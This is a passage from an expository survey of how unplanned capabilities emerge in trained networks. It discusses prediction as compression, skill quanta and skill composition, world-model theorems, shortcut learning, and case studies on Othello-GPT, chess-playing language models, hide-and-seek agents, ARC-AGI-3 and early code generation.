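These figures use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. The loss includes the 1.61 because most texts could have continued in several ways, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. Only the other two terms come from the model's mistakes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, going from 100 billion to 1 trillion training tokens lowers the total loss by 8%, from about 2.04 to 1.87, but lowers the part due to mistakes by almost 40%.

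### Prediction as compression

A good predictor of a text can also compress it, so an objective that rewards prediction also rewards compression. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain the link in *Language Modeling Is Compression* through arithmetic coding. The sender and receiver have the same network. The sender starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens, giving each a share equal to the probability the network assigns it. The sender then keeps only the share of the token that actually comes next, and divides that share in the same way for the following token. If the first token had a probability of 0.5 and the second had 0.9, the remaining range has a width of 0.45. To transmit the text, the sender picks a binary number inside the final range, which takes about −log₂ of the range's width in bits (1.15 here), plus a bit or two for the whole message.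 The receiver makes the same divisions and uses the number to read off the tokens.

That 1.15 bits is also the total loss on the two tokens, so lowering the loss on a text is the same task as shortening its compressed version. Anything that makes the text more predictable, including a procedure for addition, makes the compressed file smaller.

Delétang and colleagues tested whether the largest Chinchilla model, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text, could compress images and speech. They turned photographs and speech recordings into sequences of bytes, fed them to the model 2,048 bytes at a time, and used its predictions to compress them. This reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image compression format. It reduced the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard format for audio. This was an unplanned capability, though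 a modest one. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and a model that is good at picking up patterns from the start of a sequence can use that similarity without recognising anything in the picture. The team also trained a network with only 3.2 million parameters on Wikipedia alone. It compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its size but more than doubled the size of the images. Because it had the same objective as Chinchilla, the objective alone does not explain the breadth of Chinchilla's abilities.

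The training loss measures only the bits needed to encode the text, not those needed to store the network, so a short rule for addition doesn't necessarily beat a long table of sums. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. When they counted the parameters as part of the file, the result was 14 times larger than the original. A network with spare capacity can memorise text without increasing its loss. Training favours rules for more practical reasons. Trillions of tokens do not fit into the parameters, and developers often show the network each text only once or a few times, so what it memorises from one text mostly helps only if it applies to another.

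A later study, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), measured how well existing language models compress outside collections of text and found that their test scores rose roughly linearly with compression. This is good evidence that lower loss and broader ability go together on average, but it does not show which abilities a given drop in loss will bring.

### Skills in order of use

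Michaud and colleagues tried to say more about the order. They make three assumptions:

- Predicting text breaks down into a great many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta, and a network either has one or lacks it.
- Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequency with which text calls on them follows a power law, so that the quantum at place k in the order matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

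Once a network has learned the first n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the later ones. Adding up their shares gives a quantity proportional to n^−α, a smooth power law like those researchers observe. For six language models from Pythia, an open family of models of different sizes, α was about 0.083. At that value, the first quantum is needed about 1,800 times as often as the thousandth. If the training time for a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the thousandth also takes about 1,800 times as long to learn. Halving the avoidable loss would take roughly 4,200 times as many quanta, which explains why loss falls so slowly and why rarer skills always remain to be learned.

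To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network received a string of 100 ones and zeros and had to determine whether three particular positions contained an odd or an even number of ones. It had to learn which positions mattered, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They learned each one fairly suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because these sudden improvements came at different times.

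The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model had predicted well and grouped them by whether training on them would change the parameters in similar directions. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing numbered sequences. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this is only a rough match. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than just one. The team's explanation was that most tokens need several quanta, but they admitted that learning might instead be gradual. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces.

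Later work has kept the idea that frequency matters but found that it isn't enough. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts well how loss falls as networks get bigger, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. One thing it leaves out is that skills build on each other. Minniti and colleagues use the example of a network that has to calculate x⁸. Learning this directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times. They therefore estimate the time needed to learn a skill as

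time ∝ difficulty given the skills already learned / frequency

In their experiments with artificial tasks of equal difficulty, the network still tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. When some tasks were built out of others, the order depended on the mix of data. The network learned the component tasks first when the composite tasks appeared 1.1 times as often, but mostly learned the composite tasks first when they appeared five times as often, apparently by direct shortcuts. As Minniti and colleagues note, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that real language models tend to learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

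In the invented case of addition, the network learns useful skills from more than the one token in a million. Dates and prices also require it to read digits and keep track of their positions, so a network that has already learned to do this has much less left to learn about addition.

### Combinations of skills

Most of what impresses people about language models, such as writing a legal argument in the style of a fairy tale, takes several skills at once. Arora and Goyal argue that models should become competent at combinations of skills soon after they become competent at single ones. They model language as a set of basic skills and a very large collection of short texts, each of which requires k skills drawn at random. To measure understanding, they imagine adding simple multiple-choice questions to each text, like "Who feared violence?" in Winograd's example. A model's competence at a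 skill is the share of these questions it answers correctly across texts that need the skill. They assume that the model's errors on the questions closely track the avoidable part of its loss.

Suppose a model goes wrong on 10% of texts, and that this is good enough for reasonable competence at most single skills. Under a scaling law like Chinchilla's, making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable loss, so the larger model goes wrong on about 5% of texts. If the texts are joined in pairs, at most about 10% of the double texts contain a mistake, which matches the smaller model's error rate on single texts. If each original text uses k random skills, each double text uses 2k, which can be grouped into k random pairs. The mathematics that guarantees the smaller model's competence at single skills therefore guarantees the larger model the same competence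 at pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends this guarantee to groups of four.

With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion ways to choose four. Even a tenth of these is 40 trillion combinations, more than the number of tokens in many training sets. A model competent at that many must have learned to combine skills in ways its training text never demonstrated.

Much of this conclusion is already in the assumptions, though. Arora and Goyal rely on the scaling law for the claim that the model does well on new text, and they assume that new text mixes skills at random. If both are true, the model must handle unfamiliar combinations, but the theory does not explain how. In real text, some skills appear together more often than others. Calculus often appears with physics and rarely with fairy tales, so a model could have a low average loss and still handle the rare pairings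 badly.

It is therefore useful to test combinations directly. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including both Arora and Goyal, picked skills at random from a list and asked chatbots to write a short text using all of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at a time, and a simple probability calculation suggested that its training data could not have contained all those combinations. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reported that models given extra training on texts that combined two or three skills also got better at combining four or five, and at combining skills left out of that training. These results support the theory's main prediction, but the models had been through post-training, so the results do not isolate the effect of next-token prediction.

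### What makes indirect learning possible

Many objectives would reward intelligence if a system had it, but training on them doesn't produce it. In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) asks why next-word prediction works so much better. To predict what a character in a story will say next, a model has to separate what happened from what the character knows about it, and work out what the character wants. This is a very indirect way to learn about other minds, and the more indirect the way to learn an ability, the less likely a system is to learn it.

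Nolfi suggests that language models succeed because the prediction error is unusually informative and because written language is predictable and abundant. A robot that gets a reward only for finishing a long task learns little from most of its failures, whereas a language model gets a graded score on every token. Written text also lacks the instability of physical systems, in which tiny differences grow until the outcome can't be predicted. The skills that emerge also work together, because each one lowers the loss only insofar as it fits with the others. For example, factual knowledge is of little use for prediction unless the model has the language skills to access it.

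A model can lower its error by improving a skill, but also with tricks that have little to do with that skill. Nolfi therefore overstates how informative the error is in thinking that it always falls when a model's skills improve and rises when they get worse.

He also proposes that learning from human text can produce only abilities that the human writers had, although a model might perform them better than people do. This seems doubtful too. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the two primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, which the writer never had to do and perhaps couldn't have done. Text contains the results of many processes, and predicting a result can be harder than producing it. Training on text may not teach such abilities, however, because a task that is too hard gives the network no partial progress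 to build on.

### Agents trained by reward

The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, where the objective is to collect as much reward as possible. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as ways to get more reward. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To get nuts all year round, it needs to see them, climb to them, remember where it buried them, and keep other squirrels from stealing them. It needs no separate objective for vision or memory, provided its environment is rich enough to make them useful.

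Several critics questioned whether one number can represent what an agent should do. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to combining several aims into a single number. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards that depend only on the current situation cannot express some tasks. For instance, suppose an agent should press the same button, either left or right, in both of two rooms. Any such reward that makes both of these plans optimal also makes it optimal to press left in one room and right in the other. But as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out, the idea that reward can express every goal is an older hypothesis of Sutton's, separate from the idea that maximising reward accounts for intelligence. One could reject the older hypothesis and still think that a simple reward can produce many abilities.

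A more serious problem is that the thesis is hard to test. After an ability has appeared, one can usually describe how it helped to earn reward. *Reward is not enough* (2022) concludes that reward maximisation is too weak a framework to explain intelligence. At the least, the thesis does not predict which abilities a particular agent will acquire, or how much training it will need.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something narrower but more definite. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. It is competent if, for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.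 Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe how such an agent acts on different goals can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. If the true probability of some transition is P, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.9 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 when n is 11 and at most 0.045 when n is 101.

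The proof works by giving the agent choices between two bets. Suppose a door opens 90% of the time. If the agent presses button A, it succeeds if the door opens at most 50 times in the next 100 attempts. If it presses button B, it succeeds if the door opens more often. A competent agent presses B. As the questioner raises the threshold from 50 towards 100, a good agent will switch to A near 90. Its choices therefore reveal the probability, whether or not anyone designed it to estimate probabilities.

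Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain unplanned capabilities. The proof requires competence only at a small set of simple goals, yet the resulting world model contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in that environment. They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Those agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the estimates still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result does not extend to agents whose goals depend only on the next state. Such an agent can perform perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities, because it only picks the best action each time.

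The original proof covered agents that never act at random and can see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions, though the estimate is less accurate for agents that act at random. It also showed that the result holds for agents competent at a smaller set of goals.

The theorem establishes only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, which is less than the paper's title might suggest. Richens and colleagues note that the agent need not use this information to plan. An agent that had memorised a separate response for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, but it might be unable to handle a new kind of goal. The theorem also does not cover pretraining, since a base model has no goals to reach in an environment.

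### Shortcuts

Training favours whatever lowers the loss, which need not be a complete, general procedure. McCoy, Yao and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The correct method is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, long used online to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts.

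When a network is unsure how a message decodes, favoring the more likely sentence lowers the loss on average, because most sentences in the training text are likely ones. An exact procedure would lower the loss slightly further, but only on the rare messages where the guess is wrong, so training puts little pressure on the network to perfect one.

Later training can add a lot of skill without removing the habits that come from predicting text. In a 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason through reinforcement learning. It did much better than the two older models, particularly on unusual versions of common tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely.

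A shortcut can also produce near-perfect predictions, which makes it harder to spot. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their future positions very accurately. To test whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravity, they trained it a little further to output the force acting on each planet. Its answers were poor. The formula that best fitted them made no physical sense and changed from one set of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular cases.

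One can predict orbits without Newton's law, as Kepler did decades earlier by describing their shape. Knowing the law would not have lowered the network's loss by much, so training did little to favour it. The result is also compatible with the theorem about agents, because a world model in that theorem is anything that predicts the next state, which this network could do. The network lacked a compact description that would have carried over to other problems, the kind of description Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence.

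The loss-saving argument therefore explains only why training should produce something that predicts the answers to sums, or the movements of a planet, when these are common enough in the data. Whether that something is a general procedure depends on how well simpler methods do on the same data. In a small-scale example, Minniti and colleagues found that changing the mix of tasks was enough to make their network learn shortcuts instead of reusing its skills.

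### Whether the data does all the work

Krakauer and colleagues object that human text may in effect have programmed these behaviours into the network, and their objection now looks stronger in some ways. The order in which a network learns skills, and whether it learns a procedure or a shortcut, both depend on how often those skills occur in the data. A network trained to predict the next token in text without sums would not learn to add, however long it trained.

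A text full of sums contains examples of addition but no mechanism for adding. In Michaud and colleagues' artificial problem, the data contained only strings and correct answers, so the network had to find which three positions mattered. Likewise, in Minniti and colleagues' composite tasks, the network was never given the intermediate results. Ordinary text, such as an arithmetic textbook, does sometimes describe procedures, but the phrase "carry the one" doesn't set a network's parameters to perform that step. Training has to build the mechanism, and researchers have since looked inside networks to see what it built for addition and for board games.

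What a network learns also depends on its objective. If the same network were trained on the same trillions of tokens, but only to guess how many words each text contains, it would learn to count words and very little else, even though the data would still include sums, stories and translations. Next-token prediction is unusual because learning almost any regularity in the text helps lower the loss.

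## Game play

Board games are useful for studying the mechanisms that networks learn in training, because an ordinary program can compute the true position after every move and researchers can check a network's internals against it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with Othello-GPT, which they trained only on lists of moves.

In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter many squares. Othello-GPT received only the names of the squares where players had placed discs, a vocabulary of 60 tokens because the four centre squares are full from the start. This input did not specify that there was a board, that E3 was next to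 E4, or that discs could change colour.

The training data were 20 million games in which a program picked each move at random from the legal ones. With no strategy to imitate, a network gets the lowest loss by spreading its probability evenly over the legal moves. In new games, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on only about 110,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

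Memorisation can't explain the result. Li and colleagues also trained a network on 20 million games that all avoided one of the four possible opening moves, which leaves out a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on test games it hadn't been trained on.

Othello-GPT was nearly perfect at following the rules of Othello, but the random games it was trained on contained no information about how to win. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* therefore overstates its ability when it calls the model "a nearly perfect player". The researchers chose the data to teach the rules, so following them wasn't an unplanned capability. If Othello-GPT has a by-product, it is an internal record of the board, which neither the loss nor the data contained.

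### Reading and editing the board

Othello-GPT has eight layers, and after each one its internal state at a given move is a list of 512 numbers. Researchers train a probe, a separate and much smaller classifier, to predict the contents of each square from these numbers, using the true positions as the correct answers. If the probe also works on new games, the numbers must contain information about the board. Researchers run the same test on a network with random parameters, in case the probe is mostly computing the board position itself.

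At the best layer, Li and colleagues' probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for the random network. Their linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the 512 numbers, always got at least 20% of squares wrong.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. They had been trained to detect black and white discs, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black discs are therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed weighted sum can identify them. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.6% accurate. This format is convenient because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

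A probe can't show that the network uses the information. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues took a position, chose a disc, and adjusted the network's internal state until the probe's output indicated that the disc had changed colour. Then they let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses this information, it should predict moves that are legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it received is unchanged.

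They scored this by counting mistakes. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Editing reduced the average from 2.68 mistakes per position to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method, adding one vector to the state at every layer. This left 0.10 mistakes after changing a disc's colour and 0.02 after removing a disc.

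The unreachable boards are the most convincing evidence, because the network can't have learned from any game how to respond to them. Given these results, Krakauer and colleagues seem too harsh in doubting that Othello-GPT relies on its board. The finding also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

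### One board or many local rules

In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons in Othello-GPT found that it works out the board in an untidy way. One neuron applies roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The neuron also fires when B4 or C4 holds the player's own disc, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

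Other neurons detect patterns of discs that make one particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in just three layers picked out about three quarters of them very accurately. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses many independent rules of thumb, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a single neat algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs that the network used more than one method. From about the middle of the game, it often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. With few empty squares left, it may be possible to guess the legal moves from simpler clues. But when the team edited the network's representation of the board in late positions, its predicted moves still changed to match, with only 0.112 mistakes on average. The network seems to use both the board and the simpler clues.

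Most of this evidence concerns how Othello-GPT works out the board position, and it is compatible with the network having an internal representation of the board. An ordinary program updates the position after each move, up to 60 times in a row. Othello-GPT can't do that because it has only eight layers and can't feed the finished board from one move into the same calculation for the next. It has to reconstruct the position from the whole list of moves in a few steps, and applying many local rules in parallel may be the most practical way to do so.

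The board position seems to qualify as the compact description that Krakauer and colleagues require, since the contents of the 64 squares determine the legal moves regardless of which moves led to it. The mechanism that computes the position is much less compact.

There is some evidence that the network's internal board is more abstract than a bag of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small networks on mixtures of Othello and altered versions of it, such as one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Editing the internal board in one game with a probe trained on the other worked nearly as well as using the game's own probe. In another experiment, half of the games used scrambled names for the squares. The network's internal boards for the two kinds of game looked unrelated at first, but a single rotation lined them up almost perfectly, with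 a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors. Rules tied to particular tokens would not obviously produce such a close match.

### Chess from game records

Chess pieces move in different ways, which makes the game harder than Othello, and people have published billions of chess games. Chess also allows a simple test that doesn't require looking inside the network. If the notation gives each move as a starting square followed by a finishing square, one can give a network the starting square and check whether the piece there can move to the finishing squares the network predicts. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) used prompts of this kind, and Li and colleagues took up the idea from that paper.

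*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes a 50-million-parameter model trained to predict the next character in records of 16 million games people played on the website Lichess, written in the form "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". After training, 99.8% of the model's moves were legal. It won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Karvonen puts that setting at roughly 1,300 on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76%. All 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't repeating old games.

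A linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, against 74.7% for a random network. Karvonen then edited the model's internal board to delete pieces it was about to move. The edit raised the share of its moves that were legal on the board without the deleted piece from 40.5% to 92%.

The model also learned to estimate the players' skill. A probe could tell games by players rated below 1,550 from games by players rated above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network. Estimating skill helps the model predict moves because weak players make different moves from strong ones, but it also means that the model doesn't always play as well as it can. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the model's win rate fell from about 70% to 16.7%. He then added a vector for "high skill" to the model's internal state, and the win rate rose to 43.2%.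 In games without the random moves, adding the vector made little difference, but subtracting it cut the win rate to 11.9%.

Karvonen trained a model on records of chess games so that it would play chess, so the ability to play was planned. But he didn't give the model the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and the loss didn't reward winning. The model played reasonable moves because the people in the records had usually tried to play them.

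A chess network can also learn to look ahead without being instructed to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong program, represents good future moves and relies on those representations in some positions. Leela's developers trained it to play well, so only its use of look-ahead is a by-product.

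### Outplaying the players in the data

A model trained to imitate human players can become better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess models on Lichess games, limiting the data to players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models limited to 1,000 and 1,300 reached about 1,500, well above anyone in their training data, but the model limited to 1,500 did not surpass its best players.

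The improvement depends on the temperature, a setting that people choose when they run a model. If the model gives move i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At temperature τ = 1 the model plays each move with its predicted probability, and lower temperatures favour the most probable move. In a hypothetical position, 40% of players find the good move and the rest divide evenly among three blunders. The model would play the good move 40% of the time at τ = 1, 57% of the time at τ = 0.5, and almost always at τ = 0.1.

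A low temperature works like a majority vote among the players in the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly imitates a group of players at a temperature (τ) of 1 can't outperform the best of them, because its expected result is their average. It can at a low enough temperature if the most common move is on average better than the best player's choice. This requires players to make different mistakes. If 60% of them made the same mistake, the model would almost certainly repeat it at a low temperature.

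Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in the games of players rated up to 1,500, which may be why the third model failed. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the difference between 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players is not just random errors.

The gains came mainly from a small number of positions. For the model with the 1,000 limit, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues caution that averaging out errors is not evidence of new ideas that a human expert couldn't have had.

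The model was trained only to imitate, so this result is a by-product of its training objective. But it was not unplanned, because the team had predicted it from theory, including the need for a low temperature, and chose the data to test for it.

### A language model that could play chess

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Within days, people noticed that it could play chess if they gave it the record of a game to continue. Carlini (2023) set up a program that let anyone play against the model, and lost to the model himself. In *Playing chess with large language models*, he told readers they should be "very surprised", because OpenAI had designed the model to write English.

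The computer scientist Mathieu Acher then ran 878 games with four OpenAI models, mostly against Stockfish at various strengths. Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* reports these results:

| Model | Type | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | text completion | 70 of 439 (16%) | about 1,750 |
| gpt-4 | chat | 30 of 94 (32%) | about 1,300 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 28 of 30 (93%) | too few legal games |
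| text-davinci-003 | text completion | 72 of 73 (99%) | too few legal games |

The counts are for games against Stockfish, but those for text-davinci-003 also include some against an opponent that moved at random. A rating of 1,750 is around the level of a decent club player and far below a master.

The 16% figure overstates how often gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct broke the rules. In most of the 70 games, the "illegal move" was the text "1-0", which records a win for White. The model nearly always wrote this when it was playing Black, and usually when it was losing badly, so it could be considered a resignation. Only 0.3% of its moves were illegal, or 0.09% excluding "1-0". Acher found that 1.4% of games still had an illegal move, such as jumping over another piece, after excluding everything that looked like an easily fixed notation error. GPT-4's illegal moves were mostly real violations of the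 rules. Carlini's set-up produced no illegal moves in a few thousand moves.

The blogger Dynomight later ran similar tests, and some readers suspected that OpenAI had secretly connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to a chess program. The model's behaviour makes this unlikely. Carlini started a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model brought out its own king in reply, which is a terrible move but one people tend to play when they are joking. He also gave it puzzles in which an absurd series of moves led to the same position as in the real game, and it solved only about half as many as when it was given the real moves. A chess program needs only the position, so the earlier moves would not have affected its answers.

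Carlini suggested that the drop occurred either because the strange moves made the model predict the play of weaker players or because the model lost track of the board. Karvonen's experiments favour the first explanation, at least in part, because his model also played worse after random moves and regained much of its skill when he added the vector. Acher's results also fit that explanation, since only 2 of 73 games that began with random moves contained an illegal move.

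The chat models' poor play was harder to explain. Acher thought that training for conversation was the main cause, but he was comparing models whose training data he didn't know. The conversational format turned out to matter a lot, and the chat models had evidently learned more chess than their usual play showed. Willison (2024) reports in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that Dynomight got the chat model GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by including three examples of positions and legal replies, and by having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own. Other experimenters found that even extra training on chess worked much better when they presented the game as a single block of text than as alternating messages.

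Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also played worse at a higher temperature, with an estimated rating over all games of 1,742 at a temperature of 0 and 1,519 at 0.8. This drop would be expected if Zhang and colleagues are right about majority voting. The names and ratings in the heading of the game record made no noticeable difference, although many people had thought they explained how well the model played.

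GPT-4's chess ability was at least partly planned, whereas Carlini was surprised because he assumed that nobody at OpenAI had chess in mind. In December 2023, OpenAI researchers disclosed in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in standard notation, and only games from players rated 1,800 or higher. The rating cut-off shows that someone at the company deliberately selected for good chess.

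OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything similar about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It came out six months after GPT-4 and may well have been trained on the same games, though this is a guess. Willison thinks the special data also explain why no other company's models had shown any skill at chess by late 2024. If so, general web text was not enough at the time, and the most famous example of a language model learning a game by itself probably relied partly on special data. The games still contained no board and no explanation of how to choose a move, so the model had to learn to track the board and choose moves by itself.

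### Tools in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes two teams of simulated agents that learned to play hide-and-seek from reward, with no human games to imitate. The hiders gained reward when no seeker could see any of them and lost reward when one could. The seekers' reward was the reverse. The only other part of the objective was a penalty for straying too far from the play area. Agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they received no direct reward for doing so.

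Over hundreds of millions of episodes (single rounds of the game), the agents went through six stages:

| Episodes so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase the hiders, who run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them before hiding |
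| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later still | Hiders lock all the spare boxes before building their shelter |

The reward never changed, but each new strategy made the other team's old defence useless and so gave that team a reason to learn something else.

The researchers had supplied movable boxes and ramps and given the agents a way to lock them, so they must have hoped for some kind of tool use. The shelters were therefore planned in a broad sense, although nobody had programmed or rewarded them. Riding on boxes, by contrast, worked only because the simulation let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. Baker and colleagues knew the environment well, but they had expected the game to end with the hiders locking away the ramps and were surprised when two more stages followed. Box riding is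 a much clearer case of an unplanned capability than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess.

### Games new to the player

A system trained on one game may have little skill at games in general. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests AI systems on games they have not seen before. The player gets no instructions and must find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels add new objects and rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the games at launch, while the leading models scored under 1%.

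By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. He also gives a score of 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

*VISTA* (2026) explains that a completed level earns full marks only if the system took no more actions than people playing for the first time, and an unfinished level earns nothing. A model that worked out the rules slowly could therefore score very little.

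Some of the early difficulty also came from having to read a picture. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, and a model didn't have to match human efficiency to finish them. Still, the result suggests that models could discover the rules of unfamiliar games before their benchmark scores showed much of this ability. The software around a model also affects performance, as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores shows.

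It is hard to tell whether developers planned this ability. They can't have trained on the exact games that ARC Prize keeps private, but they can train on games of the same kind. Twenty-five such games are public, and *Witness* (2026), a study of interactive puzzles, cites several methods for training models on large numbers of automatically generated games and puzzles.

The older ARC puzzles are static grids of coloured squares. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it, which suggests that such puzzles were well represented in its training data. There is no comparable public evidence on whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained their latest models on interactive games.

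A rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months would not be surprising if companies had aimed for it, and they have a reason to want high scores on a well-known benchmark. The rise could also have come from general improvements in reasoning, vision and handling long tasks. Without knowing what the models were trained on, we can't count these scores as evidence of an unplanned capability, even if each game was new to the player.

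## Programming, and security skills that grew out of it

When OpenAI's researchers first tried out GPT-3, they found that it could write simple Python programs from short descriptions of what each program should do. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) calls this ability "rudimentary" but exciting, because OpenAI had not explicitly trained GPT-3 to write code. Web pages about programming often quote code, so GPT-3's training text presumably contained some, much as GPT-2's contained some French. But nobody seems to have included it to teach GPT-3 to program, so the ability is a fairly clear by-product.

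Programming soon became a planned capability. Chen and colleagues suspected that a GPT model would program much better if it had more code to learn from. They collected Python files from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. They then trained models of various sizes, called Codex, on 100 billion tokens. The training objective was still next-token prediction, so only the choice of training text reflected the developers' new goal.

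### Testing whether a program works

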